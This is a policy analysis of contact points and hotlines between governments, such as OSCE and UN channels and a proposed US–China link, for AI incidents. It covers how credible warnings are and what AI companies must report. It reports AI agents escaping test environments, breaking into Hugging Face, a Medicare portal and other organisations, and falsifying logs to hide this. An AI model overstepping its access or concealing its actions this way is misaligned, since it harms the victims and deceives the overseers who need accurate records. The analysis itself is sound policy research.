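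The ministers' dialogue met three times by the end of 2016, and the two governments announced that the hotline was working. In October 2017 the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, where both sides said they would keep the hotline. The new dialogue did not go on to meet regularly, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise about trade secrets. There is no public account of either government using the hotline in a serious incident between them, though it may have carried routine requests that neither announced.

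The American–Russian link survived the end of the meetings about cyber threats because it belonged to an office with other work. The American–Chinese hotline depended on its meetings, where officials could regularly check that it worked and complain if it didn't. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a new channel for AI incidents instead of reviving the hotline, although an AI agent that breaks into foreign servers would also concern cybercrime investigators.

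### The European network

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but not China. They adopted eleven voluntary measures on cyber security in 2013 and five more in 2016. Under one of them, each state names a contact for cyber matters. About 60% had done so in 2015. By 2023, according to an OSCE anniversary booklet, 56 of the 57 had. Pleil credits the rise to years of persuasion and training by the organisation's secretariat.

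States typically name a technical contact from the national response team and a policy contact from the foreign ministry. In the hospital case, the technical contact could ask for a list of the machines the agent was using, while the diplomat asked whether the other government knew about it. A state with only a diplomat might get an answer but not the list, while one with only a technician might learn how to block the agent but not whether the incident was an attack. Governments commit to reporting any change in their contacts within 30 days.

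The secretariat has tested the network twice a year since 2016. In the easiest of these communication checks, contacts confirm within 24 hours that their details are correct. In harder ones, the secretariat invents an incident that crosses several borders, and contacts have 48 hours to work through it with counterparts in other countries. Pleil describes the response rate as good overall but gives no figure. The secretariat reports the results to members without naming states, which spares governments embarrassment but prevents them from learning from the reports whether a neighbour they worry about replies.

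The secretariat does not track how often states use the contacts in earnest, but Pleil found three governments that have described doing so:

- Kazakhstan asked another state for information during a cyber incident.
- The Czech Republic warned other members about malicious activity against hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Germany has shared information on major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for local governments.

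These are sensible uses, and the Czech warning may well have helped hospitals in other countries. But none of the uses, as publicly described, involved one government asking a rival whether it was behind an attack.

Another OSCE measure allows a state that has suffered a serious incident, and suspects another member on limited evidence, to request a consultation before accusing anyone in public. Germany and Switzerland led the work on a procedure for these consultations, and states practised it in tabletop exercises in 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2025, twelve years after states adopted the measure, Pleil reported that none had yet used it in a real case.

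Ukraine had several occasions to consult Russia during those years. It blamed Russia for attacks on its power grid, for NotPetya and for the intrusions that accompanied the invasion of 2022. It probably saw little point in asking about these attacks when it already felt sure Russia was responsible. Consultation is more useful when the victim is in doubt, as the hospital's government would be, but the record contains no real example of that either.

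Attendance at the contacts' annual meeting in Vienna has also fallen. The OSCE reported 86 contacts from 51 states in June 2024 and 63 representatives from 41 states in June 2026. Two meetings are too few to show a trend, and a tight travel budget could explain the difference. But a state stays on the list whether or not its contact knows anyone else there, so the number of listed states could stay at 56 out of 57 even if fewer contacts knew each other.

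### The United Nations directory

Regional networks leave many pairs of countries without a shared list of contact points. The ASEAN Regional Forum includes both the United States and China, but it has relied mainly on workshops, and Pleil reports that geopolitical tensions often bring it to a stalemate. One answer was a global directory, which UN expert groups suggested in 2013 and 2015 and Russia took up in 2022. *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy* called direct communication between national authorities "a strategic and urgent issue".

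UN members agreed by consensus that year to create the directory, only months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), states postponed the practical questions because they worried about sovereignty and misuse, and the UN did not launch the directory until 9 May 2024.

States nominate diplomatic and technical contacts for the directory, and most have named both. The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs keeps the list on a password-protected site, but governments exchange messages through whatever channel they agree on. Under the agreed procedure, an official asking about an incident calls or emails the relevant contact, describes the incident and its urgency, and names the agency that will handle it. The contact either answers immediately or promises to look into it and, where appropriate, estimates when an answer will come. The exchange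 stays confidential unless both governments agree to share it.

The second kind of reply is close to the bare acknowledgement that Ruhl's proposed text link would allow. But the directory is voluntary, so the official is not obliged to send even that, or to follow it with an answer.

Ninety-two states had named contacts by the launch. The number rose to 111 in December 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Dedicated stakeholder session* (2024), and to 116 in February 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). By the middle of that year, according to Pleil, about 120 states had named roughly 300 contacts in total. The UN has 193 members, so more than 70 governments had still named nobody, and new ones were joining slowly.

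Twice a year the UN sends every contact a test message, called a ping, and asks them to confirm receipt. Dominioni gives the deadline as 24 hours and Pleil as 48. In June and December 2024, between 60 and 70% replied. That is not very impressive, because answering a ping requires no investigation or ministerial permission and can't embarrass anyone. On the other hand, the directory was new, and a state with two contacts can still be reached if one of them misses an email. The published figures end in 2024, so it is unclear whether the rate has improved.

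In March 2025 the UN also held its first simulation, an online tabletop exercise in which contacts practised using the directory across time zones. Côte d'Ivoire has since proposed regular exercises that would include national response teams as well. Such exercises would be a better test than a ping, because in a real incident the contact has to find the people who understand it.

### The permanent mechanism

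The working group that created the directory finished in July 2025. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has taken over its work, including the directory. The General Assembly established it under resolution 80/16, and its members elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, to chair it for 2026 and 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. The directory no longer depends on a negotiation with an end date, but EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the new body inherits the divisions that shaped two decades of talks. Some states think the existing voluntary rules are sufficient, while Russia wants binding ones.

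At the mechanism's first full session, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements and a better directory, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian association that took part in the preparations. Few delegations opposed the directory itself, but several were uneasy about how states would use it. Argentina's delegate argued that, however many tests states ran, the directory would succeed only if they trusted it enough to use it when they needed to, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript of the debate.

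Australia's delegate warned against overwhelming contacts with requests or creating "unreasonable expectations of response". Ireland's delegate asked states to use the directory in good faith. Neither accused anyone of abusing it, but they may have had in mind a government that sends a rival dozens of inquiries about minor intrusions, waits for the deadline to pass, and announces that the rival refused to cooperate. Some states had objected in earlier talks to using the directory for political judgements about another state's conduct.

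Small countries face a simpler difficulty. Vanuatu's delegate said that the same few officials often run the directory, a separate 24-hour network under the UN convention on cybercrime, the links between response teams, and various regional arrangements. If a warning about an AI system arrived through three of these channels, with slightly different details each time, those officials would first have to work out whether they were dealing with one incident or several.

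The European Union sees the directory as most useful where governments have no bilateral or regional contact, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. By that standard, it adds little between the United States and China, which already have several lines but have had trouble getting answers on them. It could matter more if an AI agent built in one of those countries harmed a third country that had no regular contact with either government's cyber officials. The mechanism's smaller working groups are due to discuss the practical questions in December 2026.

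### Response teams and personal trust

The technicians who deal with intrusions have their own channels for reaching each other, often older than the official lists. Many national response teams belong to FIRST, an international association. According to Digital Watch, the Netherlands asked UN negotiators to recognise FIRST as an existing channel of communication. Pleil reports that response teams in Southeast Asia have met twice a year since 2020 to share threat intelligence and coordinate their defences, and that the region's governments are setting up a joint team in Singapore.

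Tonga gives the clearest account of what such ties can do. Its delegate told the July meeting that the country's response team, founded in 2016, had spent a decade working with other Pacific teams and building "the personal trust on which crisis cooperation depends". When hackers attacked Tonga's health system in 2025, those relationships brought specialist help quickly. Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming the party it held responsible. This is Tonga's own account of its success, and the help came from friendly countries it had no reason to suspect. Still, the hospital's government would need the same kind of fast, specialist help.

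Personal trust matters because sharing evidence is risky. A technician who hands over server logs also reveals what the country's defences can detect, and perhaps which hospital had not installed last year's security update. Most people would rather send that information to someone who has kept a confidence before than to a stranger on a UN list. Acquaintances can also talk before either ministry has cleared a statement.

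These ties are also lost when officials move on, which is why Vanuatu's delegate asked for continuous training. And they depend on governments allowing them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has suspended its agreement on exchanging information with Russia, and a technician would take a personal risk by quietly calling a colleague in a country that his government regards as an enemy. Very little is public about what the American and Russian response teams exchanged under the 2013 arrangement, so the one formal attempt to build such ties between these two rivals is hard to assess.

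The OSCE has tried to build personal ties between contacts through study visits, online sessions and the annual meeting in Vienna. These ties may be the most valuable part of its network. A contact who has met a counterpart is more likely to answer a strange late-night message from them with a phone call than to ignore it out of suspicion. If the counterpart has moved on, the directory should give the successor's number.

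### Few known uses between rivals

Many governments have enrolled, but enrolling is the easiest part of the job. Pleil observes that governments find it easier to agree on the wording of such measures than to carry them out, and that progress is easiest to monitor when a measure asks for something concrete, such as naming a contact. A foreign ministry can name a contact in an afternoon, without first deciding what it would admit to a rival or who would approve the answer.

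Fifty-six OSCE members and roughly 120 UN members have named contact points, but the only publicly documented uses in a crisis between rivals are the message of October 2016 and perhaps a few others that officials have mentioned without details. The cases that governments describe with pride mostly involve warning partners or getting help from them. Asking an adversary about an attack and getting an answer that changes a decision is harder, and there is no well-documented example of it.

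Some successes may never have been made public. The UN procedure requires confidentiality, the OSCE doesn't count real uses, and a government that has cleared up a misunderstanding has little reason to publicise it. But there are unlikely to be many such cases. The Czech Republic, Germany, Kazakhstan and Tonga all chose to describe their experiences, and the 2016 message reached the press within weeks. If rivals had often settled cyber incidents this way over thirteen years, a former official would probably have said so by now.

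Leaving contacts unused has also done little harm so far. Pleil notes that none of the known operations in which intruders posed as someone else, or exploited another group's intrusion, led to an escalation. Governments have generally taken weeks or months to respond to cyberattacks with statements, sanctions and indictments. That gives an embassy time to ask most of the questions an emergency contact would, whereas officials in the hospital case have only until the end of the day.

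## Why would a rival believe a warning?

A government that attacked a hospital network on purpose would also want to call it an accident. If the victim believed the story, the attacker would escape retaliation and might keep its access. So in the hospital case, when the company's government calls to say that a test has gone wrong, the call alone proves very little. It is evidence of an accident only to the extent that an innocent government would be more likely to make that call than a guilty one.

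Under the American proposal of September 2026, either side could tell the other when an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which relays Reuters reporting.

Distrust makes it harder for a rival to accept that a failure was accidental. According to a paper from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, "What is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent."

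Today, both governments would receive a warning with suspicion. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the charge groundless. In November, Scott Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports. His claim is wrong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, but it suggests how he might receive a call from Beijing. A Chinese national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model, according to *Beijing and Washington Can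 Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* by Xiao (2026), the Tsinghua centre's deputy director. If a warning blamed a private company, the people receiving it would already doubt that the company had acted alone.

### What makes a message credible

A warning is more convincing if it comes early, particularly before the victim has noticed anything. A government running a secret operation would rarely volunteer a warning then, because it would alert the target. In the hospital case, once the hospitals have traced the traffic, an attacker could send the same message with almost nothing to lose. The company's government therefore has perhaps two hours in which its warning would be most convincing.

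Technical details make a warning more believable if the receiver can check them against its own evidence. In 1967, for example, Soviet ships could check Johnson's denial that American aircraft had joined the attack on Egypt. A warning about a runaway AI agent might include similar details to check, such as when the test began, which addresses the agent used and which machines it entered.

But an attacker knows these things too, so an accurate list doesn't show whether the sender ordered the intrusion. The most persuasive details are those an attacker could not reveal without ruining its own operation, such as every remaining way into the network and the flaw that let the agent in. A government that wanted to keep its access might admit to ten compromised machines and omit an eleventh, so the hospital's defenders should look hardest for what the list leaves out.

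A government could send a false account in good faith if an AI agent has altered the records of the company involved. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. It would be better to check the account against records that the agent could not reach, such as an internet provider's.

The receiver's own evidence can also be wrong. Suppose Beijing had truthfully described the cargo before the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. American officials would have compared that account with an intelligence report and might have concluded that Beijing was lying. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026).

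Help in stopping the damage is useful even to a receiver who doesn't believe the explanation. If the company's government says it will cut off the agent at 3 p.m., and the traffic stops then, the hospitals are safer whoever sent the agent. An attacker can also call off its own attack, but it then gives up whatever it was trying to achieve. Xiao reports that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the Hugging Face agents. Anyone can run a model of that kind on their own machines, so this help didn't depend on trusting a foreign official.

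Past messages count most when the receiver was able to check them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that American officials give their Chinese counterparts a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let them ask questions. This would be one way to begin a record of messages that China can check. The timing is good because the emergency is over and the United States isn't asking China to refrain from retaliating. China could compare the briefing with the public accounts, and would learn something about how candid the Americans are when the facts embarrass them.

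### A worked example

How much should a warning change the receiver's mind? The numbers below are all invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any others.

Suppose the hospital's government initially sees a 40% chance that the intrusion is deliberate and a 60% chance that it is an accident. It expects the other government to send a warning in only 70% of accidents, because officials will sometimes be unaware or too slow, and to falsely claim an accident in 20% of deliberate attacks. Out of 1,000 such intrusions, it would expect 400 attacks and 600 accidents.

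| What the receiver gets (invented numbers) | Attacks | Accidents | Chance that it is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain warning | 80 | 420 | 16% |
| A warning with checkable details | 20 | 420 | About 5% |
| No warning | 320 | 180 | 64% |

A plain warning arrives in 80 of the 400 attacks and 420 of the 600 accidents. Since 80 of these 500 warnings are lies, the estimated chance of an attack falls from 40% to 16%. In the second row, warnings must include details the receiver can check, which an attacker is assumed to manage only 5% of the time. Then 20 of 440 warnings are lies, and the estimate falls to about 5%. The last row covers the 500 cases without a warning, under the first row's assumptions. Of these, 320 are attacks, so the estimate rises to 64%.

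A plain warning is evidence of an accident, even though any liar could send one, because plain warnings are three and a half times as common after accidents as after attacks. Warnings with checkable details are 14 times as common after accidents as after attacks. If attackers and innocent governments sent warnings equally often, a warning would leave the rival's estimate at 40%, however sincere it sounded.

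The second row probably overstates the effect of a detailed warning, because it assumes that innocent governments could supply good details as often as a plain warning, which is unlikely in the first hours. If they could do so in only 35% of accidents, a detailed warning would lower the estimate to about 9%. That is still a large change, but more innocent governments would have nothing to send that the receiver could check.

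The result depends heavily on the receiver's starting estimate. A receiver that shared Bessent's view of Chinese models might begin by putting the chance of an attack at 80%. On the same assumptions, a plain warning would lower that only to 53%, still slightly more likely than not, while a warning with checkable details would lower it to 22%. The more hostile the relationship, the more a warning needs checkable details to be believed.

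These figures also treat every intrusion as either an accident or an attack. A third possibility is that an intelligence service sends an AI agent to copy files quietly, and the agent also disables the hospital's scheduling system. The government responsible could truthfully say it never meant to harm patients, without mentioning that it had ordered the break-in.

### What silence comes to mean

Creating the channel gives the hospital's government a reason to expect a call. If none comes, its estimate that the other government is guilty rises from 40% to 64%, as the last row of the table shows. This happens even if the other government is innocent and hasn't called because it doesn't know about the accident or is still waiting for the company's lawyers.

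Without a channel, silence is much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an explanation would reach the hospital's government by the end of the day, through embassies or personal contacts, in only 10% of accidents and 5% of attacks. Hearing nothing would then raise the estimated chance of an attack from 40% to about 41%, because an explanation was unlikely to arrive in either case.

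Setting up a contact point has a real drawback for the governments that are worst informed about their own companies, because a rival may take their silence after an accident as a sign that it was deliberate. A rival that knew a government often missed its companies' accidents could allow for this. If it expected a warning in only 30% of accidents, silence would raise its estimate that an incident was deliberate to just 43%. But a warning would also reassure it less, lowering the estimate to 31% instead of 16%. A government therefore can't fully solve the problem by admitting that it often misses accidents.

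One remedy is to send the message "we have seen the reports and do not yet know". A guilty government could easily send it too, so the receiver should leave its estimate roughly where it was. An innocent government is still better off with an estimate of 40% than 64%. Sending the message requires only an official who is awake and allowed to send it, but such officials have been scarce in Beijing.

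American officials may have learned from the Soviet hotline to expect a swift reply to crisis messages, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, while Beijing evidently sees such messages differently. If China stays silent in accidents and attacks alike, its silence carries almost no information. An American official who doesn't know this history, or who thinks the new channel has changed China's behavior, could mistake an ordinary Chinese silence for an admission.

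Silence can also reassure, if the two sides have agreed that it should. General Milley reportedly promised China in 2020 that he would call before any American attack, so the absence of a call would mean that no attack was coming. With an AI channel, officials would learn to find silence alarming once an incident had begun. Milley's promise was also weaker evidence than a warning with checkable details, because the Chinese could test it only by waiting to see whether an attack came unannounced.

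### Does contact build confidence?

Supporters of contact points usually expect them to carry warnings and also, through regular contact, to make the two sides more confident in each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure, VOA reports. Research on how states signal to each other supports a narrower version of this claim.

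Theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) uses a mathematical model of crisis bargaining to show that cheap talk can change an adversary's beliefs about the speaker's intentions, even though each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. Besides standing firm or backing down, a threatened state in the model can build arms, find new allies, mobilise troops or strike first. Making a threat risks provoking one of these responses, so states have less reason to make empty threats.

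Trager's result about threats applies only partly to assurances. Saying "it was an accident" is meant to calm the other side, so it doesn't carry the risk that discourages governments from bluffing when they make threats. But the government still admits that one of its companies lost control of a machine, which invites demands for compensation or restrictions. An attacker who expects retaliation might think the lie is worth those consequences. An attacker whom nobody has yet detected would be foolish to tell it, which is another reason to value early warnings.

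*The Might of the Pen* (2003) offers a theory closer to the needs of a contact point. It treats diplomacy as a game that the same states play repeatedly, in circumstances that change each round. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate, and to get what it wants, in the near future. States therefore have a reason to be honest about small matters, so that others will believe them about large ones. In this theory, confidence comes from a reputation for telling the truth, and meetings would help only by giving each side more statements to check.

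Both works are theoretical, and their assumptions may not hold between Washington and Beijing over AI. The two governments might face few serious cross-border accidents, and a reputation for honesty built on, say, one message every three years would grow very slowly. It is also doubtful that a record in one field carries over to another, since a country can be scrupulous about announcing missile tests and still lie about its hackers.

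The historical evidence is harder to interpret than supporters suggest. Several of the American calls that Beijing refused or left unanswered came after years of contact between the two sides. Successes are also hard to credit to the measures. Governments often agree on them soon after a scare, when relations would probably have improved anyway, so almost any measure adopted then would look effective in a before-and-after comparison. Separating the two effects would require similar pairs of rivals that had similar scares and adopted nothing, and there are too few of these for a firm answer.

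The longest relevant test is the unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have held for seven years. R. David Edelman, who takes part for the American side, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that mutual interest has sustained it and that the two governments still do not trust each other on these issues. His colleague Ryan Hass describes progress as jagged, since some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others occasionally bring a jump. Hass also calls the official Geneva talks of 2024 "shambolic", because the two delegations arrived expecting different agendas. Talks like these can lower each side's opinion of the other.

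Xiao uses a more modest phrase, "building technical confidence", and proposes a joint working group that would meet regularly to compare experience as models change. This is a reasonable aim if it means that each side learns how the other tests models and investigates failures. An American engineer who knows how a Chinese laboratory runs its tests can better judge whether a report of an escaped agent is plausible, whatever either side thinks of the other's government.

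### Deception and false reassurance

The obvious objection is that an attacker could use a contact point to lie. It could announce an accident, promise help and use the pause to move deeper into the network. It might ask the defenders to leave certain machines switched on, supposedly so that its engineers could recover the agent. Kosygin's first hotline message in 1967 may have been a mild case of this. Simon and Simon suspect it was meant to buy time for the Arab armies.

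The receiver can decide how to limit the damage separately from whether to retaliate. The hospital's government can disconnect the infected machines, patch the others and divert ambulances immediately, as it would in an attack. The warning should affect only whether it retaliates, and how soon. Waiting until tomorrow to hit back at a rival's power grid usually does little harm, while hitting back over an accident could do a great deal.

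That reply is weaker when waiting is itself dangerous. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports the view of Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate may not be able to treat a reassuring message as a reason to wait, even at 5%. Sisson and Jiang both propose limits on what autonomous systems may do to nuclear command networks, which would make an emergency call less likely to be needed. A contact point probably could not settle such a case by itself.

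A reassuring message can also be honest but wrong. The company may tell its government that it has shut down the agent when a copy is still running on a rented server abroad. The government passes this on, and the hospitals reconnect their machines too early. Johnson's message about the USS Liberty was similarly out of date, but it did no harm. To reduce this danger, senders can separate what they have checked from what the company has told them, and receivers can treat "it is over" as a claim to test.

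A warning can also mislead if the two governments use the same term differently. A government that gave an agent very loose orders might sincerely call the result an accident, while the victim would call it an attack. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because each could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy.

Another objection is that one false message could ruin the channel. In the worked example, suppose the hospital's government catches the other side in a lie and now expects false warnings in 60% of attacks instead of 20%. The next plain warning would lower its estimate only from 40% to 36%. Even honest warnings from the other side would then have little effect, perhaps for years.

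This risk also gives governments a reason not to lie, since a country with many AI companies will probably need others to believe it about a real accident one day. That reason is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a government about to start a war would gladly sacrifice its reputation for a few hours of confusion. For smaller operations, the threat of losing the channel may well be enough to prevent a lie. *The Might of the Pen* places the penalty for a bluff in the near future, so a state could later regain trust. Checkable details would help, because they persuade even a receiver who no longer trusts the sender. An honest mistake should do less harm than a lie if the sender corrects it before the other side finds it.

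### Is shared interest enough?

Some supporters argue that the two governments don't need to trust each other. The Center for American Progress says talks require only that both sides understand how severe the risks are. It reasons that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, that an uncontrolled AI could threaten its rule by causing nationwide chaos, and that the party probably fears American laboratories more than its own. If so, Beijing would want to hear about American accidents out of self-interest. Edelman's account of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue supports the view that self-interest can keep people talking.

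George Chen of The Asia Group takes the opposite view, telling The Straits Times that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built." Xiao is somewhere between them and thinks meaningful progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", which new sanctions just before a meeting would damage.

They partly answer different questions. Shared interest can explain why both governments would set up a channel, keep it staffed and want to use it after an accident. It helps much less in judging whether a particular message is true, because an attacker also wants to avoid retaliation. The argument from shared interest is strongest when an AI agent is damaging both countries at once, since neither government is then likely to have ordered it. In the hospital case, only one country is being harmed. Its officials would have little reason to accept an appeal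 to common interests, but they could start checking a list of infected machines within minutes.

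## How would a government learn of an AI emergency in time?

A warning to a rival government is most convincing in the first hours of an emergency, but a government usually can't give one that early unless a company alerts it first. In the best-documented case of 2026, news of an AI agent's intrusion took 92 days to reach the office of the affected country's prime minister. The company that ran the agent did not notice the intrusion for up to 54 of those days.

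In the hospital case, an engineer first has to notice that the agent has left its test environment. Managers and lawyers then have to agree to tell the authorities. The official who gets their report has to realise that it concerns another country and get permission to call. Someone abroad then has to reach the people who run the hospitals' network. A contact point between governments speeds up only the last part of this process.

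### The Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI research team was using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website of national health insurance statistics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, learned of the breach only when OpenAI wrote to it.

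The government later presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events. The table gives Australian dates.

| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June | 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI investigates before telling Australia | 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 |
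| The warning moves through the Australian government to the prime minister's office | 10 September | 19 September | 9 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put OpenAI's delay at 84 days, counting from 18 June to 10 September. That count seems to mix US and Australian dates, because the breach happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Measured in a single time zone, the gap is just under 83 days.

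The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It evidently had the records it needed but had not examined them. Without the Hugging Face incident, it might have taken much longer to look.

OpenAI then waited another four weeks before sharing the news. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation first so that it could give agencies a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. During those weeks Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who by Marles's account did not mention it. It is unclear whether Altman knew.

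On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. OpenAI will publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to press reports that an Australian official passed on to colleagues. Cases that affect a third party go on its "Slow Track", where it promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". Keeping a weakness from the public until the owner has fixed it is sensible, but it doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the owner.

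The last nine days of the delay occurred inside the Australian government. OpenAI had sent its warning to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said it attracted hoaxes. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, on a Friday afternoon. They began validating its claims on Monday and confirmed them on Tuesday, 15 September. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, learned of the breach at 5.26 p.m. that day, and Services Australia took the site offline at 6 p.m.

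The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident on Saturday the 19th. So did Australia's AI Safety Institute, after a ministerial adviser texted the agency to ask whether anyone had involved the institute. Staff had marked the incident as "low" in impact, which fairly described the damage to a statistics website but gave nobody a reason to tell the country's AI specialists that an American company's agent had broken into a government system.

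OpenAI's email should have been easy to believe, because it arrived before the victim had noticed anything and offered supporting evidence. It still took more than five days to reach the signals directorate, although Australia and the United States are close allies and the company was offering to help. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that OpenAI's report was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. A designated contact would have helped most with getting the report to the right place.

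Information Age's timeline up to 19 September includes no American officials. OpenAI dealt directly with the foreign agency, which was probably faster than going through Washington. But an American company might hesitate to write directly to a Chinese ministry about a break-in, and the ministry might be even slower to trust the email.

### Hugging Face and Anthropic

In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the victim knew about the attack at least four days before the developer knew of its own part in it. OpenAI's technical report and contemporary press accounts date the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

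An enquiry from the victim's government may be the quickest way for a developer to discover that its agent has escaped. If the victim had been a hospital network in China instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have called Washington on 16 July to ask whether the attack was American. An honest American official would have had to say that nobody knew, but could have asked the large AI companies to search their records that day.

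On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had compromised three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, an opinion essay, mentions the incidents without naming the organisations. According to Anadolu, the evaluations dated back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest incident more than three months after it happened. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case on 9 September.

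These incidents became known at around the same time, and in OpenAI's case one discovery clearly led to another. This suggests companies find such events when they look for them. The number of disclosures is also a poor guide to the number of incidents, because a company that reviews its records carefully will have more to disclose than one that doesn't.

### What companies must report

Several laws now require AI companies to report some incidents to a government. The laws differ in which incidents they cover, how soon a company must report, and which office receives the report.

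| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline for a first report | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
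| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents under a definition close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
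| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Incidents in the upper three of four grades of severity | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | In force since November 2025 |
| China's 2025 national emergency plan | The plan lists AI security incidents as a type of emergency | No AI deadline for companies | Directs party and government bodies | In force |

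Under the EU's code, the two-day limit applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the underlying duty in the Act still applies to the company. A separate article of the Act covers systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. An amending law postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so that article has little effect for now.

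The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered any of these duties. It injured nobody and stopped no essential service. The model was internal, and the EU's rules apply mainly to models that a company has put on the market. SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could spend weeks disputing whether an agent looking up medical spending meets that test.

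The reporting rules would cover the hospital case better, but still with gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury. While ambulances are driving to the next city and all the patients are still alive, the company could argue that it has nothing to report. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger doesn't clearly solve this, because it applies to events that are already critical safety incidents. In Europe, the company would have two days to report if the disruption were both serious and irreversible, but it may not count as irreversible if the hospital's computers work again within days.

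China's deadlines are by far the shortest. A provincial office that receives a report of a major incident has another hour to tell the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so in theory Beijing could know within five hours. But the measures concern harm to networks and data that a company operates in China. If a Chinese laboratory's agent were damaging a hospital in Ohio, the laboratory might reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report this because its own network was working normally. The emergency plan only partly fills this gap. Elmgren and Koh note that it places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, which gives officials a basis for responding once they know about one.

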